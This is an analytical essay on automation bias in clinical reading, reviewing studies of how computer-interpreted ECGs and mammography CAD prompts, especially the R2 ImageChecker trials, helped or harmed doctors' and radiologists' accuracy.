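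Hospital doctors have similar trouble. In *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial flutter and atrial fibrillation from a surface electrocardiogram*, internists' diagnoses of atrial fibrillation were right in 212 of 246 cases (86%), but their diagnoses of flutter were right in only 12 of 22 (55%). The Swedish program was also worse at flutter, being right 66% of the time, compared with 93% for fibrillation. Doctors therefore probably make some of the same errors as a program without its influence. But the internists may have seen computer printouts, in which case some of their errors could have come from the computer.

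Skill and deference are also hard to separate in principle, because a doctor may defer for lack of skill. A family doctor who isn't confident of finding P waves, and who knows that the program is right about fibrillation 93 times in 100, has a sensible reason to accept its diagnosis. Accepting a diagnosis of flutter is much riskier, because the program was wrong a third of the time, but few doctors are likely to know that its accuracy differs so much between the two.

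A doctor's interpretation in the notes does not prove that the doctor read the tracing, because someone who writes "ECG: atrial fibrillation" may have copied the top line of the printout. Eight of the Swedish records contained no interpretation.

None of these record studies had a control condition, so they cannot separate out the errors that doctors would have made anyway. In the Pittsburgh trial, residents reached the computer's wrong conclusion about 35% of the time without seeing it. If that rate applied to the 77 Swedish cases, doctors would have made about 27 of the 36 accepted errors anyway, and the printout would account for about nine. The residents were reading a different mixture of findings, so nine is not an estimate for Sweden, but it does show how far the count of 36 could overstate the computer's influence.

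Which remedy would work depends on the cause. Training would help doctors who can't recognise the rhythm, while hiding the computer's reading until they have committed to their own would help those who defer to it. Neither would do much about tracings that nobody opens. Lindow and colleagues propose a check that does not depend on the cause. Every Swedish patient who starts an anticoagulant is referred to an anticoagulation service, which could have skilled readers look at the ECG again. The review *Computer interpreted electrocardiograms* (2017) also calls a second look by an experienced reader essential.

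Review by just any doctor is a weaker safeguard. In *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm*, Smith, Rapin and colleagues (2019) compared a conventional program's readings before and after doctors reviewed them, using 500 ECGs on which either that program or a newer one had diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The program's readings were right on 80.2% of the ECGs, and the reviewed readings on 90.0%. The doctors corrected only 62% of the program's errors. By subtraction, they must also have introduced errors on about a dozen ECGs that the program had read correctly.

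### What the edits show

Many hospitals keep both the program's text and the doctor's final report, so researchers can count how often doctors change the text across far more ECGs than a reading experiment could include. The largest recent count, *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, covers 159,630 ECGs finalised by 104 physicians at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles between 2011 and 2023. The physicians changed 31.3% of the reports.

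This rate does not measure automation bias. The researchers counted any difference in the text as a modification, so rewording a correct statement counted the same as deleting a false diagnosis of infarction. They also had no independent expert reading to show which reports needed changing. If a program is wrong on 100 of 1,000 tracings, doctors at two hospitals could each change 310 reports, a modification rate of 31%. Those at one hospital might correct all 100 errors, while those at the other mostly change the wording and correct only 20.

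For the same reason, a change in the rate over time is ambiguous. At Cedars-Sinai it fell unevenly, from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 47.6% in 2015–16 and 18.4% in 2023. The researchers suggest that newer versions of the program made fewer errors, which is plausible. But doctors would also make fewer changes if they had come to trust the program and checked it less.

The uneven pattern by experience is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that experience may bring more scrutiny or more confidence in overruling the program, but the most senior physicians changed only slightly more reports than the least experienced. A few physicians had read most of the hospital's ECGs, so the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 ECGs from each of the eight busiest physicians, who account for half the data. The difference between two experience groups may therefore reflect the habits of one or two people.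 The researchers also excluded reports that no physician had reviewed and physicians who changed more than 95% of their reports.

In the reports that they modified, physicians deleted statements about ischaemia and infarction 7,290 times and added them only 869 times. As a result, about 93% of such statements in the final versions of these reports had come from the program. Physicians added abnormal rhythms much more readily, and about a third of the rhythm statements in the final versions were their own. There are two possible explanations, which the edits alone cannot distinguish. The program may print infarction too readily, as Katoh and colleagues say designers intend, which leaves a lot to delete and little to add. Or physicians may be good at rejecting a false infarction that is in front of them but poor at noticing one that the program missed, which would be an omission error.

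Kraik and colleagues obtained an independent reading of each of 526 ECGs. Trained medical students read the tracings first, and two cardiologists who had not seen the computer's text then checked them. The researchers classified 193 of the computer's 208 errors. Among these, the computer missed an abnormality in 112 tracings and reported a false one in 111, and some tracings had both kinds of error.

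The 39% error rate should not be generalized to all ECG programs, because the study tested only one model of machine on adults who had reported cardiovascular complaints and agreed to take part. More than half had high blood pressure. Such people have more abnormalities for a program to miss or misname than people at a routine check-up. The program made errors on 46% of tracings from people aged 60 or over and 32% from younger people. The researchers cite an earlier series in which a device misread 206 of 2,072 ECGs, or about 10%, and Katoh and colleagues warn that reported rates vary with the type of institution.

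In the Polish sample, the machine missed signs of ischaemia on 43 tracings and falsely reported them on 31. If the Los Angeles program erred in similar proportions, physicians who caught both kinds of error equally well would have added ischaemia statements at least as often as they deleted them. Instead, they deleted them about eight times as often. This is only a hint that doctors overlook what the program leaves out, because the machines and patients were different and a busy physician may not bother to add a minor T-wave change.

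## Cancers that the mammography software left unmarked

The ECG edits at Cedars-Sinai were only suggestive evidence that doctors overlook what a program leaves out, because nobody had established what each tracing showed. Mammography suits the question better because a biopsy, or a clear result at the next screening round, settles whether a woman had cancer. The software's prompts are also on record, so researchers can identify the cancers it failed to mark.

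The main British evidence began as an evaluation of the R2 ImageChecker, then the leading computer-aided detection (CAD) product. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, reported two experiments for the National Health Service, the first of which they had published in 2004. They wanted to know whether the software improved readers' accuracy, and in particular whether a less qualified reader using it could replace the radiologist who gives each mammogram its second reading.

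Fifty readers took part in the first experiment: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. They read 180 cases, of which 60 were cancers. Screening had found 40 of these. The other 20 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, and a panel had judged that the original readers should have caught them. Every reader saw every case twice, at least a week apart, once with the prompts printed on paper and once without. The researchers randomised the order for each reader and told readers to examine the films as they normally would before looking at the prompts.

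The prompts made no detectable difference to sensitivity or specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without prompts. Taylor and colleagues then ran a second experiment that favoured the software. It used 44 cancers that film readers had previously missed, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that the software had prompted. Sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, which fell just short of statistical significance.

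An average effect of zero could mean that readers ignored the prompts, or that the prompts helped on some films and harmed on others. Taylor's group gave their raw data to Eugenio Alberdi and his colleagues at City University in London, engineers and psychologists who study how people and machines fail together. They wanted to estimate how likely a reader is to err on a case where the software has erred, but the trial contained too few of those cases. The software had missed about 16 of the 60 cancers, and most of those films had prompts elsewhere on the breast. Only one or two cancers in each set of 60 cases had no prompt at all.

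### A test set full of the software's misses

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers. Nine had no prompts at all (unmarked), and 11 had prompts only in the wrong places (wrongly marked). The software had correctly marked the other ten. The cases came from the manufacturer, which had used them to train the program.

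The researchers did not tell readers that the software would miss two-thirds of the cancers in the new set, compared with about 30% in the earlier sets. Readers who knew this would presumably have discounted the prompts, and the experiment would have measured how people use software they know to be poor. So the new set had to look like a continuation of the trial, in which all 20 readers had taken part. The instructions and the number of cases stayed the same. The new set had only five more cancers than the earlier set with the most, and the software correctly marked one fewer than its lowest count in the earlier sets.

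The disguise seems to have worked, although only ten of the 20 readers returned the questionnaire used to check it. Four of the ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and eight found the cases as easy as before or easier. Five thought the prompts were more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

Those five had noticed a real difference. The new set had 27 cases without a prompt, while no earlier set had more than 13. The paper gives the software's specificity on the new set as 27%, which is within the earlier range, but its table shows that 18 of the 30 healthy cases had no prompt, which is a specificity of 60%. Readers may therefore have trusted the software more than they had in the trial, even though it deserved less trust on this set.

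The 20 readers saw the set once, always with the software (Study 1). Their average sensitivity was 52%, against 76% with prompts in the original trial. The researchers had planned to stop there, since they only wanted an error rate. But such a low figure could mean either that the missing prompts had misled the readers or that the cancers were very hard to see. To find out, the researchers recruited 19 other readers for a control condition, who read the same films without the software (Study 2).

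| Case type (number) | Correct with software (Study 1) | Correct without it (Study 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% | −16 points |
| Correctly marked cancers (10) | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Wrongly marked cancers (11) | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Unmarked cancers (9) | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| Healthy, with prompts (12) | 92% | 87% | +5 points |
| Healthy, no prompts (18) | 94% | 88% | +6 points |

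The difficulty of the films and the software each explained some of the misses. Readers missed 54% of the unmarked cancers without the software and 79% with it, so about two-thirds of the misses with the software would probably have happened anyway. Without Study 2, one might have blamed the software for all of them.

Six experienced readers from Study 2 re-examined the 30 cancers, knowing where each one was, and judged that six were probably undetectable by mammography. The software had left four of these unmarked and wrongly marked the other two. Excluding all six raised average sensitivity to 61% with the software and 73% without it, and the difference remained statistically significant. On the unmarked cancers, readers were then right 33% of the time with the software and 54% without it, but only five such cancers remained.

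### How much of the gap is the software's doing

Alberdi and colleagues would have preferred to randomise readers between the two studies, but they thought of Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. The two groups' results could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the prompts. The Study 1 group appeared better qualified, with 12 radiologists among its 20 readers against six among 19 in Study 2, though Taylor's trial had found no significant difference between types of reader.

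When the software marked a cancer correctly, its prompt should have helped readers or at worst made no difference. Yet the Study 1 readers, who had the prompts, were right about these cancers 81% of the time, compared with 90% for readers without them. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, it suggests that Study 1 readers were more reluctant to recall women, whatever the software did. They also recalled fewer healthy women, which is consistent with that reluctance.

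If that reluctance accounts for 9 points of the difference on every kind of cancer, the missing prompts could explain the other 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers. Without the six cancers that were probably undetectable, 12 of 21 points remain. On wrongly marked cancers, only 4 points remain with all the cancers included, and 3 without those six.

The paper gives no confidence intervals for these gaps, but its test statistics imply standard errors of about 6 points for the 9-point gap and 5 points for the 25-point gap. If the two gaps were independent, the 95% interval would run from about zero to about 32 points for the 16-point remainder, and from about −2 to 26 for the 12-point remainder. The actual intervals should be somewhat narrower, because the same readers produced both gaps and a cautious reader is cautious throughout. But these intervals account only for the choice of readers.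 With nine or ten cancers in each group, a different selection of films could also have changed the result.

Subtracting percentage points is also a problem because caution lowers scores only a little on cancers that nearly everyone sees and much more on cancers that readers disagree about. Comparing odds allows for this. On correctly marked cancers, the odds of a correct decision were about 2.1 times as high without the software as with it. If the same factor applied to the unmarked cancers, the 46% in Study 2 would correspond to about 29% for a group as cautious as Study 1's. Study 1's readers scored 21%, which is 8 points lower. Without the six doubtful cancers, the same calculation gives a gap of only about 3 points.

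All of these subtractions could also be too large, because the software itself may have caused the 9-point gap, for instance by making its users more cautious in general. So the two studies are compatible with anything from a negligible effect of missing prompts to one as large as the raw 25 points. They justified looking further, and the original trial was the obvious next place to look because each reader served as their own control.

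### The same readers with and without prompts

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, split the trial's results by whether the software had been right. On cancers the software had missed, readers were wrong 57.1% of the time without prompts and 59.4% with them. On cancers it had marked correctly, they were wrong 14.0% of the time without prompts and 12.4% with them. Neither change was statistically significant, and the 2.3-point increase in errors on missed cancers was much smaller than 25 points.

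A control also matters when counting changed decisions, because readers vary from one session to the next. On cancers that the software had missed, readers were right without the prompts and wrong with them in 89 pairs of readings, about one in eight. In another 73 pairs, the same readers were wrong without the prompts and right with them. Across the whole trial, readers changed about 28% of their recall decisions on the same film between sessions.

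One difference in the trial was too large to be noise. Among healthy cases that the software did not mark, readers recalled 15.5% when they read without the software and 9.7% when they could see that there was no prompt. The same readers read the same films in randomised order, so they must have been treating the absence of a prompt as information, which made them more accurate on these cases. A reader who relaxes on seeing no prompt will usually be right, but will be wrong about the few women whose cancer the software has missed.

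To examine what happened within individual films, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, used the paper forms on which readers had marked each suspicious spot and rated how suspicious it was. They compiled 2,889 reports on 59 of the cancers, then excluded the 14 cancers that every reader had recalled both times, leaving 45. An expert radiologist identified 82 features of cancer on these films. The software had correctly prompted 48, left 33 without a prompt, and prompted one as the wrong type of lesion. The researchers counted that one as unprompted too.

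With the software, readers were 1.6 points more likely to mark a correctly prompted feature than they were without it, and 4.7 points less likely to mark one of the other 34. Both effects were statistically significant. They nearly cancel because 48 features were correctly prompted, so the average across all the features was a loss of 1.0 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The trial's main result, which showed no overall difference, had hidden these opposite effects. In 2013 the same group re-analysed the data to find out which readers gained and which lost.

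The break-even formula from the Pittsburgh ECG trial also applies here. With a gain of 1.6 points from a correct prompt and a loss of 4.7 from a missing one, software would have to prompt about 74% of such features for readers to find more of them with it than without it. In this trial it prompted 59%. The calculation covers only the harder cancers, leaving out the 14 obvious ones, and it treats every feature alike even though finding one of several may be enough to recall the woman.

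In a separate count by prompt, false prompts made readers 12.3 percentage points more likely to mark a spot and 4.9 points more likely to rate it suspicious. True prompts raised both likelihoods by only 2.8 points. Rating a healthy spot suspicious because the software prompted it is a commission error, although some of these spots may have deserved a second look.

The forms also showed that readers sometimes recalled a woman with cancer because of the wrong spot. This happened in 13.5% of recalls on the 45 cancers, and the number of such recalls was the same, 196, with and without the software. These recalls may help explain an odd result in the follow-up studies. All 20 readers with the software missed two unmarked cancers, while six of the 19 readers without it recalled one and four recalled the other, though several judges could not see some of the hardest cancers even with a magnifying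 glass. Perhaps some readers in Study 2 recalled those women for the wrong spot.

Alberdi and colleagues call these results preliminary. A single expert determined where the cancers were, and the readers all came from the same trial, which used one product, and had little experience with it. Other teams have found the same pattern. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a study by Taplin and colleagues (2006) in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without software. Patient Care, a magazine for clinicians, reported that the two sessions were six months apart and that overall sensitivity barely changed, from 63.2% without the software to 62% with it. Sensitivity for visible masses rose when the software marked them and fell when it did not.

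The chapter also covers an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues controlled the quality of the prompts. Seven radiologists read the same kind of images without prompts and with prompts that had four combinations of missed cancers and false prompts. Worse prompts made them miss more cancers in the areas without prompts. The experiment had few readers, but changing the prompts and measuring the errors gives more direct evidence of cause than comparing two groups of people.

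### Stopping early, or taking a missing prompt as reassurance

Alberdi and colleagues proposed two explanations in 2004. In the first, which comes from the research on pilots and students, a reader who sees no prompts pays less attention, stops searching early and never notices the cancer. In the second, the reader notices something ambiguous, sees that the software has not marked it, and decides that it is probably harmless. Both kinds of miss are omission errors. A reader who is reassured by a missing prompt is also using a detection aid to make a diagnosis, against the advice on the device's label.

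Direct observation suggests that readers missed these cancers more because the absence of a prompt reassured them than because they paid less attention. Over about a month in total, sociologists on the team watched readers in the trial and in everyday screening, filming them and asking them to think aloud. Some readers used the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. Others recalled doubtful cases because of a prompt, including one who said "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". In their 2005 paper, the team reported no evidence of reduced attention in the trial or the follow-up studies, though they still considered it plausible.

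The lesion-level results don't show whether readers overlooked unprompted features or noticed and dismissed them. Readers who noticed a feature but found it less suspicious should still have marked it, with a lower rating. But marking at any level of suspicion fell by 4.7 points, slightly more than the 3.7-point fall in features rated suspicious, which suggests that readers overlooked some features. However, a reader who noticed a feature and dismissed it completely would have had no reason to mark it, so the forms would look the same in either case.

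Eye-tracking gives early stopping more support. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*, Trafton Drew and his colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston found that people searching with CAD concentrated on the marked areas and spent less time looking elsewhere. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports shorter gazes when a newer AI aid missed the cancer. Both things probably happen.

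The handbook chapter adds a third possibility, that a reader who knows prompts are coming may be less inclined to recall a doubtful case on first viewing, expecting the software to flag it if it matters. That reader never changes an answer because of a missing prompt, and breaks no rule. But the doubtful case is then recalled only if a prompt appears, so a cancer that the software misses is not recalled.

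Alberdi and colleagues argue that it may be rational for readers to rely on the absence of a prompt, because most films carry false prompts and a film without any is more informative. Figures from the trial support this. The software left 21 of the 120 healthy cases without a prompt, and four or five of the 60 cancers. Suppose it did the same among 1,000 women at screening, eight of whom had cancer, so that each woman's risk was 0.8% before anyone looked at the prompts. About 174 women would have no prompt, and on average fewer than one of them would have cancer, a risk of less than 0.4%. The other 826 would have a risk of about 0.9%. A prompt therefore barely changes the risk, while the absence of one more than halves it.

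There are two problems with dropping a finding because the software left it unmarked, though. First, the reader is judging a film on which something already looks slightly wrong, and the software does worst on such films. In the trial, readers without the software missed 14% of the cancers that it had marked correctly and 57% of those that it had missed. A missing prompt is therefore weakest as evidence when a hesitant reader most wants help. Second, the two possible errors are not equally bad. Halving a small risk of cancer may not justify dropping a finding if a mistake would delay treatment by a year or more.

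The explanations also have different remedies. Reading the whole film before seeing any prompts should protect against early stopping, but the trial's readers were told to do this and still seem to have taken reassurance from missing prompts afterwards. The remedy for that is a rule that readers may add a recall after seeing the prompts but never withdraw one. An Italian study counted its results as though every reader had followed such a rule.

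### Interval cancers in Tuscany

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) seems at first to contradict the British results. The study used a different company's software and 120 mammograms from the Florence screening programme, which the original readers had all reported as negative. Thirty-one of the women developed cancer within two years. In 11 of these cases, a reader could have seen the abnormality on the old film without help. The other 20 showed only minimal signs, which are easier to see once the reader knows where the cancer appeared. Nineteen radiologists read the films without the software and then, a week or two later, with it.

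With the software, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and recalls of healthy women rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Both changes were statistically significant. Seventeen of the 19 radiologists found more cancers with the software. Sensitivity rose from 50.2% to 62.6% for the 11 clearly visible cancers and from 22.3% to 30.7% for the 20 with minimal signs. But with and without the software, readers recalled healthy women nearly as often as women with minimal-sign cancers, so much of the gain on those cancers may have come from recalling more women in general.

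If a radiologist recalled a case in the first session, Ciatto and colleagues counted it as recalled with the software too, whatever the radiologist decided in the second session. Only a new recall on a film that the software had marked could change the score. They chose this rule because it matches the software's intended use. But under this rule neither sensitivity nor the recall rate can fall, so the results cannot show omission errors that the software causes.

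According to their discussion, the software failed to mark 16 of the 31 cancers, though an earlier passage implies 15. With 19 radiologists, that makes 304 readings of unmarked cancers. The radiologists reported a suspicion of cancer in 77 of these readings (25%) without the software and in only 31 (10%) with it. If both counts cover all 304 readings, the radiologists lost a net 46 detections, compared with the 58 that the software added under the counting rule. If the radiologists' second answers had counted as given, the gain would have been at most 12 detections in 589 readings, and sensitivity would have risen from 32.2% to about 34%.

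The fall of 15 points is also close to the 12 to 16 points left over from the British follow-up, though that may be a coincidence. The Italian radiologists always read without the software first, so tiredness or impatience on the second reading could explain part of the fall. And 15 of the 16 unmarked cancers were of the minimal-signs type, on which radiologists without the software did little better than chance in choosing whom to recall, so some of the 46 lost detections were probably lucky guesses, perhaps at the wrong spot.

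So the Italian result is better described as the benefit for readers who never dismiss a finding because the software left it unmarked. Even for them, Ciatto and colleagues estimated that the software would raise the sensitivity of a real screening programme by only about 0.9 percentage points, because most interval cancers are not visible on the earlier film.

Gilbert, McGee and colleagues (2005) give more direct evidence against an omission effect in *The Effect of CAD Prompts on Reader Behaviour*, a conference abstract from an evaluation in the UK screening programme. They concluded that missing prompts did not adversely influence the radiologist, and suggested that going back over the mammogram may improve performance. That is plausible for a reader who does go back over the whole film. But the abstract is weaker evidence than the studies of Taplin's 19 radiologists and the trial's 50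 readers, which compared readers' results with the software to their own results without it.

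## Which readers and which cancers the software helped or harmed

In the British trial, 50 readers judged the same 60 cancers with and without the R2 ImageChecker, and on average the software made no detectable difference. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*. They concluded that the software helped most of the readers slightly on the easier cancers but considerably harmed the six best readers' performance on the difficult ones.

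### Why the reader and the software must fail on different cancers

Engineers often guard against failure by duplicating a component. An aircraft with two engines can fly on one, but the second engine is no protection if both run on the same contaminated fuel. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this reasoning to mammography, treating the reader and the software as two components that search the same film. The probability that a cancer escapes both is:

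*P*(both miss) = *P*(software misses) × *P*(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two tend to miss the same cancers. It is zero if their failures are unrelated and positive if the cancers that are hard for one are also hard for the other. A buyer should want it to be negative, which means that each tends to find the cancers the other misses.

In the trial, the software clearly tended to miss the same cancers that readers missed without it. It failed to mark 15 of the 60 cancers (25%), and unaided readers missed cancers 24.7% of the time. If these failures had been unrelated, both would have missed the cancer in about 6% of readings, but both missed it in about 14%.

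The software mostly marked cancers that readers were less likely to miss, which limited how much it could have helped. Alberdi and colleagues counted 741 errors by unaided readers on cancers, 314 of them on the 45 cancers that the software marked and 427 on the 15 that it did not. If readers had accepted every correct prompt and kept all their own correct recalls, the software would have prevented 314 errors and raised their sensitivity by 10.5 percentage points. A program that marked only the other 15 cancers would have had a sensitivity of 25% instead of 75%, but it could have prevented 427 errors. Strigini and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that a designer should sometimes accept a less accurate program if its failures differ more from the reader's.

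The actual gain in the trial was about 0.6 points. The formula's estimate may differ because, when applied to figures for unaided readers, it assumes that people search just as well with the software. Strigini and colleagues doubted this assumption, and Povyakalo's method doesn't make it.

### Measuring the cancer and the reader

Povyakalo and colleagues defined the difficulty of a cancer as the share of readers who missed it without the software. If 10 of the 50 readers missed a cancer, its difficulty is 0.2. Eighteen of the 60 cancers had a difficulty of zero because every reader recalled them, and the average difficulty was 0.24.

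Discriminating ability, a measure of a reader's skill, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Suppose a reader working without the software recalls 48 of the 60 women with cancer and 24 of the 120 healthy women. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, so discriminating ability is 0.60. A second reader recalls 54 of the women with cancer but also 48 of the healthy women. Sensitivity is then 0.90 and specificity 0.60, so discriminating ability is 0.50, lower than the first reader's even though the second found more cancers. Someone who recalled women at random would score about zero, and a perfect reader would score one. The trial's readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, with an average of 0.57.

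### Two regressions and the difference between them

Povyakalo and colleagues estimated the probability that a reader would recall a woman with cancer, based on the cancer's difficulty and the reader's discriminating ability. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and fitted one regression to the readings without the software and another to the readings with it.

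A stepwise procedure determined the form of the equations. It started from a constant, then added or removed terms (powers of difficulty, powers of ability, and products of the two) as long as this improved the fit after a penalty for complexity. Both final equations contained products of difficulty and ability, so the effect of a reader's skill can vary with how hard the cancer is.

The impact of the software is the predicted probability of recall with it minus the predicted probability without it. For a reader with an ability of 0.51 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.28, the predicted probability was 75.0% with the software and 66.3% without it, an impact of +8.7 percentage points and the largest gain in the main analysis. The largest loss was 22.5 points, for a reader with an ability of 0.758 and a cancer with a difficulty of 0.50.

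Impact can also be calculated from changed decisions. Over two sessions, a reader may be right about a cancer both times or wrong both times. The decision is aided if the reader recalls the woman only with the software, and hindered if the reader recalls her only without it. The probability of being right with the software is therefore *P*(right both times) + *P*(aided), and the probability of being right without it is *P*(right both times) + *P*(hindered). Subtracting one from the other gives:

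impact = *P*(aided) − *P*(hindered)

The trial produced 2,988 complete pairs of readings of cancers, each pair being one reader's decisions on the same case with and without the software. In 220 pairs the reader recalled the cancer only with the software (aided), and in 202 only without it (hindered), a net gain of 18 recalls, or 0.6 percentage points. Decisions therefore changed in about one pair in seven, but nearly all of the changes cancelled out. Because readers vary between sessions anyway, a single hindered decision is not evidence of harm, but an excess of hindered over aided decisions is if it is too large to be chance. Povyakalo and colleagues also fitted equations directly to the aided and hindered decisions and found the same pattern of impact.

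### How the gains and losses cancelled

To check the equations against the raw data, the researchers split the readers at an ability of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, which made four groups.

| Readers and cancers | Possible pairs of readings | Sensitivity without software | Change with software (95% interval) | Recalls gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, 45 easier cancers | 1,980 | 89.8% | +1.6 points (0.3 to 2.8) | about +32 |
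| 6 most discriminating readers, 45 easier cancers | 270 | 92.2% | not reported | – |
| 44 less discriminating readers, 15 difficult cancers | 660 | 29.3% | not reported | – |
| 6 most discriminating readers, 15 difficult cancers | 90 | 40.4% | −14.5 points (−25.7 to −3.4) | about −13 |
| All | 3,000 | 75.3% | +0.6 points | +18 |

The changes in the last column, which I calculated from the others, account for the whole average effect. A gain of 32 recalls and a loss of 13 leave a net gain of 19. The trial's total was 18, so the two groups without a reported change must have lost about one recall between them. The software may have affected neither group, or one may have gained about as many recalls as the other lost.

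The software's small gain per reading applied to two-thirds of the readings and its large loss to only 3%, so the net effect was about half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero in a trial of this size. With the software, the six best readers' sensitivity on difficult cancers fell to about 26%, slightly below the other 44 readers' sensitivity without it.

Taylor and colleagues, who ran the trial, had looked for a difference between able and less able readers and found none. The two results are compatible. If the six best readers lost 13 recalls on difficult cancers and none on easier ones, their sensitivity over all 60 cancers fell by only 3.6 points, which is easy to miss with so few readers. The loss is obvious only when the cancers are also separated by difficulty.

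A different mix of readers or cancers could have turned the average gain into a loss. If the other two groups were unaffected, the overall gain would disappear once the best readers made up about 25% of readers instead of 12%. It would also disappear if about 45% of the cancers were difficult instead of 25%. Povyakalo and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating from an average over a small, artificial sample.

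Counting recalls also overstates the software's benefit where two people read every mammogram, as in the British programme. The gain was greatest on cancers that a randomly chosen reader without the software would miss about 28% of the time, and the loss was greatest on those missed about 50% of the time. If these rates were typical, about 9 of the 32 gains and 7 of the 13 losses would remain after a second reader, reducing the net gain from 19 to about 2.

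### Six readers and a line drawn afterwards

The evidence for the loss is weaker than the confidence interval suggests. It rests on six readers and 15 cancers, and on a drop of about 13 from the 36 recalls these readers had made unaided. Povyakalo and colleagues chose 0.65 as the dividing line after seeing where the estimated impact turned negative, then tested the division on the same data. A line chosen this way will usually pick out a group with bad results, even if they are partly due to chance, and the interval of 3.4 to 25.7 points does not allow for this. They fairly describe the analysis as exploratory, and only new readers and new films could confirm the finding.

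The evidence for the largest estimated loss, 22.5 points, is weaker still, because only one of the 50 readers had an ability above 0.75. The estimates for the least able reader are erratic for some subsets of cancers. For cancers found at screening, the equations give a loss of 30 points on an easy cancer and a gain of 29 points on a difficult one. For interval cancers they give roughly the reverse. Such large swings for one reader are probably the result of fitting noise.

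Another possible problem is regression to the mean. The researchers used the session without the software both to measure each reader's ability and as the baseline for measuring the change. Some of the six best readers probably did unusually well in that session, so they would have done worse in the other one even if the software had no effect. Povyakalo and colleagues reply that ability and sensitivity in the unaided session were not significantly correlated, so choosing readers for their ability did not amount to choosing those with unusually high sensitivity.

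I find this only partly reassuring. The correlation had a p-value of 0.08, and sensitivity is one of the two ingredients of discriminating ability.

Luck could account for at most about 10 points of the six readers' 14.5-point fall on the difficult cancers. They recalled 40.4% of these cancers unaided, against 30.6% for all 50 readers, so they would have fallen by about 10 points in the other session if their whole advantage had been luck. It can't all have been luck, since each reader's ability score is based on 180 films, but luck could still explain a good part of the loss. It explains very little of the gain on the easier cancers, where the 44 other readers were only 0.3 points below the average and gained 1.6.

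In their 2008 analysis of readers' marks on individual features, Alberdi and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging ability and difficulty over both sessions. They still found that the best 10–20% of readers did worse with the software on moderately difficult features. This gives some support to the 2013 result, though it comes from the same trial.

The regressions also cover only the women with cancer. If the six readers became more reluctant to recall women when using the software, they may have recalled fewer healthy women too, and that benefit would not appear in the impact figures.

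### Whether the loss was automation bias

The most natural explanation is that the best readers took a missing prompt as reassurance. The software marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers, according to the table that compares it with the readers. (That table implies that the software marked 41 cancers in all, but another in the same paper gives 45.) A skilled reader who suspected one of the other 11 but was unsure could have dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it, which would be an omission error.

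But some of the estimated harm occurred where the software's prompts were correct. The 2008 loss among the best readers was on correctly prompted features, and the 2013 equations for correctly prompted cancers also give a large loss for the best reader. Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant change in the raw data for either the correctly prompted cancers or the others, so the data do not show which kind of cancer accounts for the loss.

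Alberdi and colleagues suggest that prompts may distract the most skilled readers, or that, because so many prompts are false, these readers may become less suspicious of a doubtful feature when the software marks it. Either effect would be harm caused by the software, but neither is automation bias, because a reader who dismisses a correct prompt is trusting the computer too little.

It is also unclear why the best readers were the ones who did worse with the software. In the Brno ECG experiment, wrong proposals did more damage to the less specialised doctors. Alberdi and colleagues argue in their handbook chapter that less sensitive readers were very unlikely to recognise the difficult cancers anyway, so they had few correct recalls to lose. The 2013 figures don't fit this explanation well, because the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 29% of the difficult cancers without the software.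 Those 193 recalls were far more than the six best readers made.

The chapter cites a study by Galletta and colleagues (2005), which found that when spelling and grammar software failed to flag an error, more skilled writers suffered more than less skilled ones. Perhaps expertise helps people reject a wrong suggestion but helps less when the software misses an error, because there is no suggestion to question. That would reconcile the ECG and mammography results, but neither experiment tested it.

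The British follow-up experiment suggests that the harm extended beyond the very best readers. When cancers that were probably undetectable are excluded, readers with the software did 21 points worse on cancers it had not marked than a separate group without it, a gap that is hard to attribute to a small minority. Either the less discriminating readers also recalled fewer unmarked cancers and made up for it on other cancers, or much of the gap came from differences between the two groups of readers.

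All these results concern version 2.2 of one product, which the trial's readers used between 2001 and 2003 with prompts printed on paper. Povyakalo and colleagues say that even a new release of the same tool might have different effects. The numbers are therefore weak evidence about a modern system, but the method can be applied to any aid if the same people have worked both with and without it.

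### The claim on the device label

The FDA approved the ImageChecker in June 1998. According to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record, the device is meant to bring regions to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading is complete. The label also claimed that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased" when the device is used as labelled. Povyakalo and colleagues point out that their results appear to contradict this claim.

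If a radiologist reads the film normally, then looks at the prompts and only ever adds findings, the software can't cause a miss. The trial's average result supports this claim, since readers missed slightly fewer cancers with the software than without it. The losses among the best readers, if real, contradict it.

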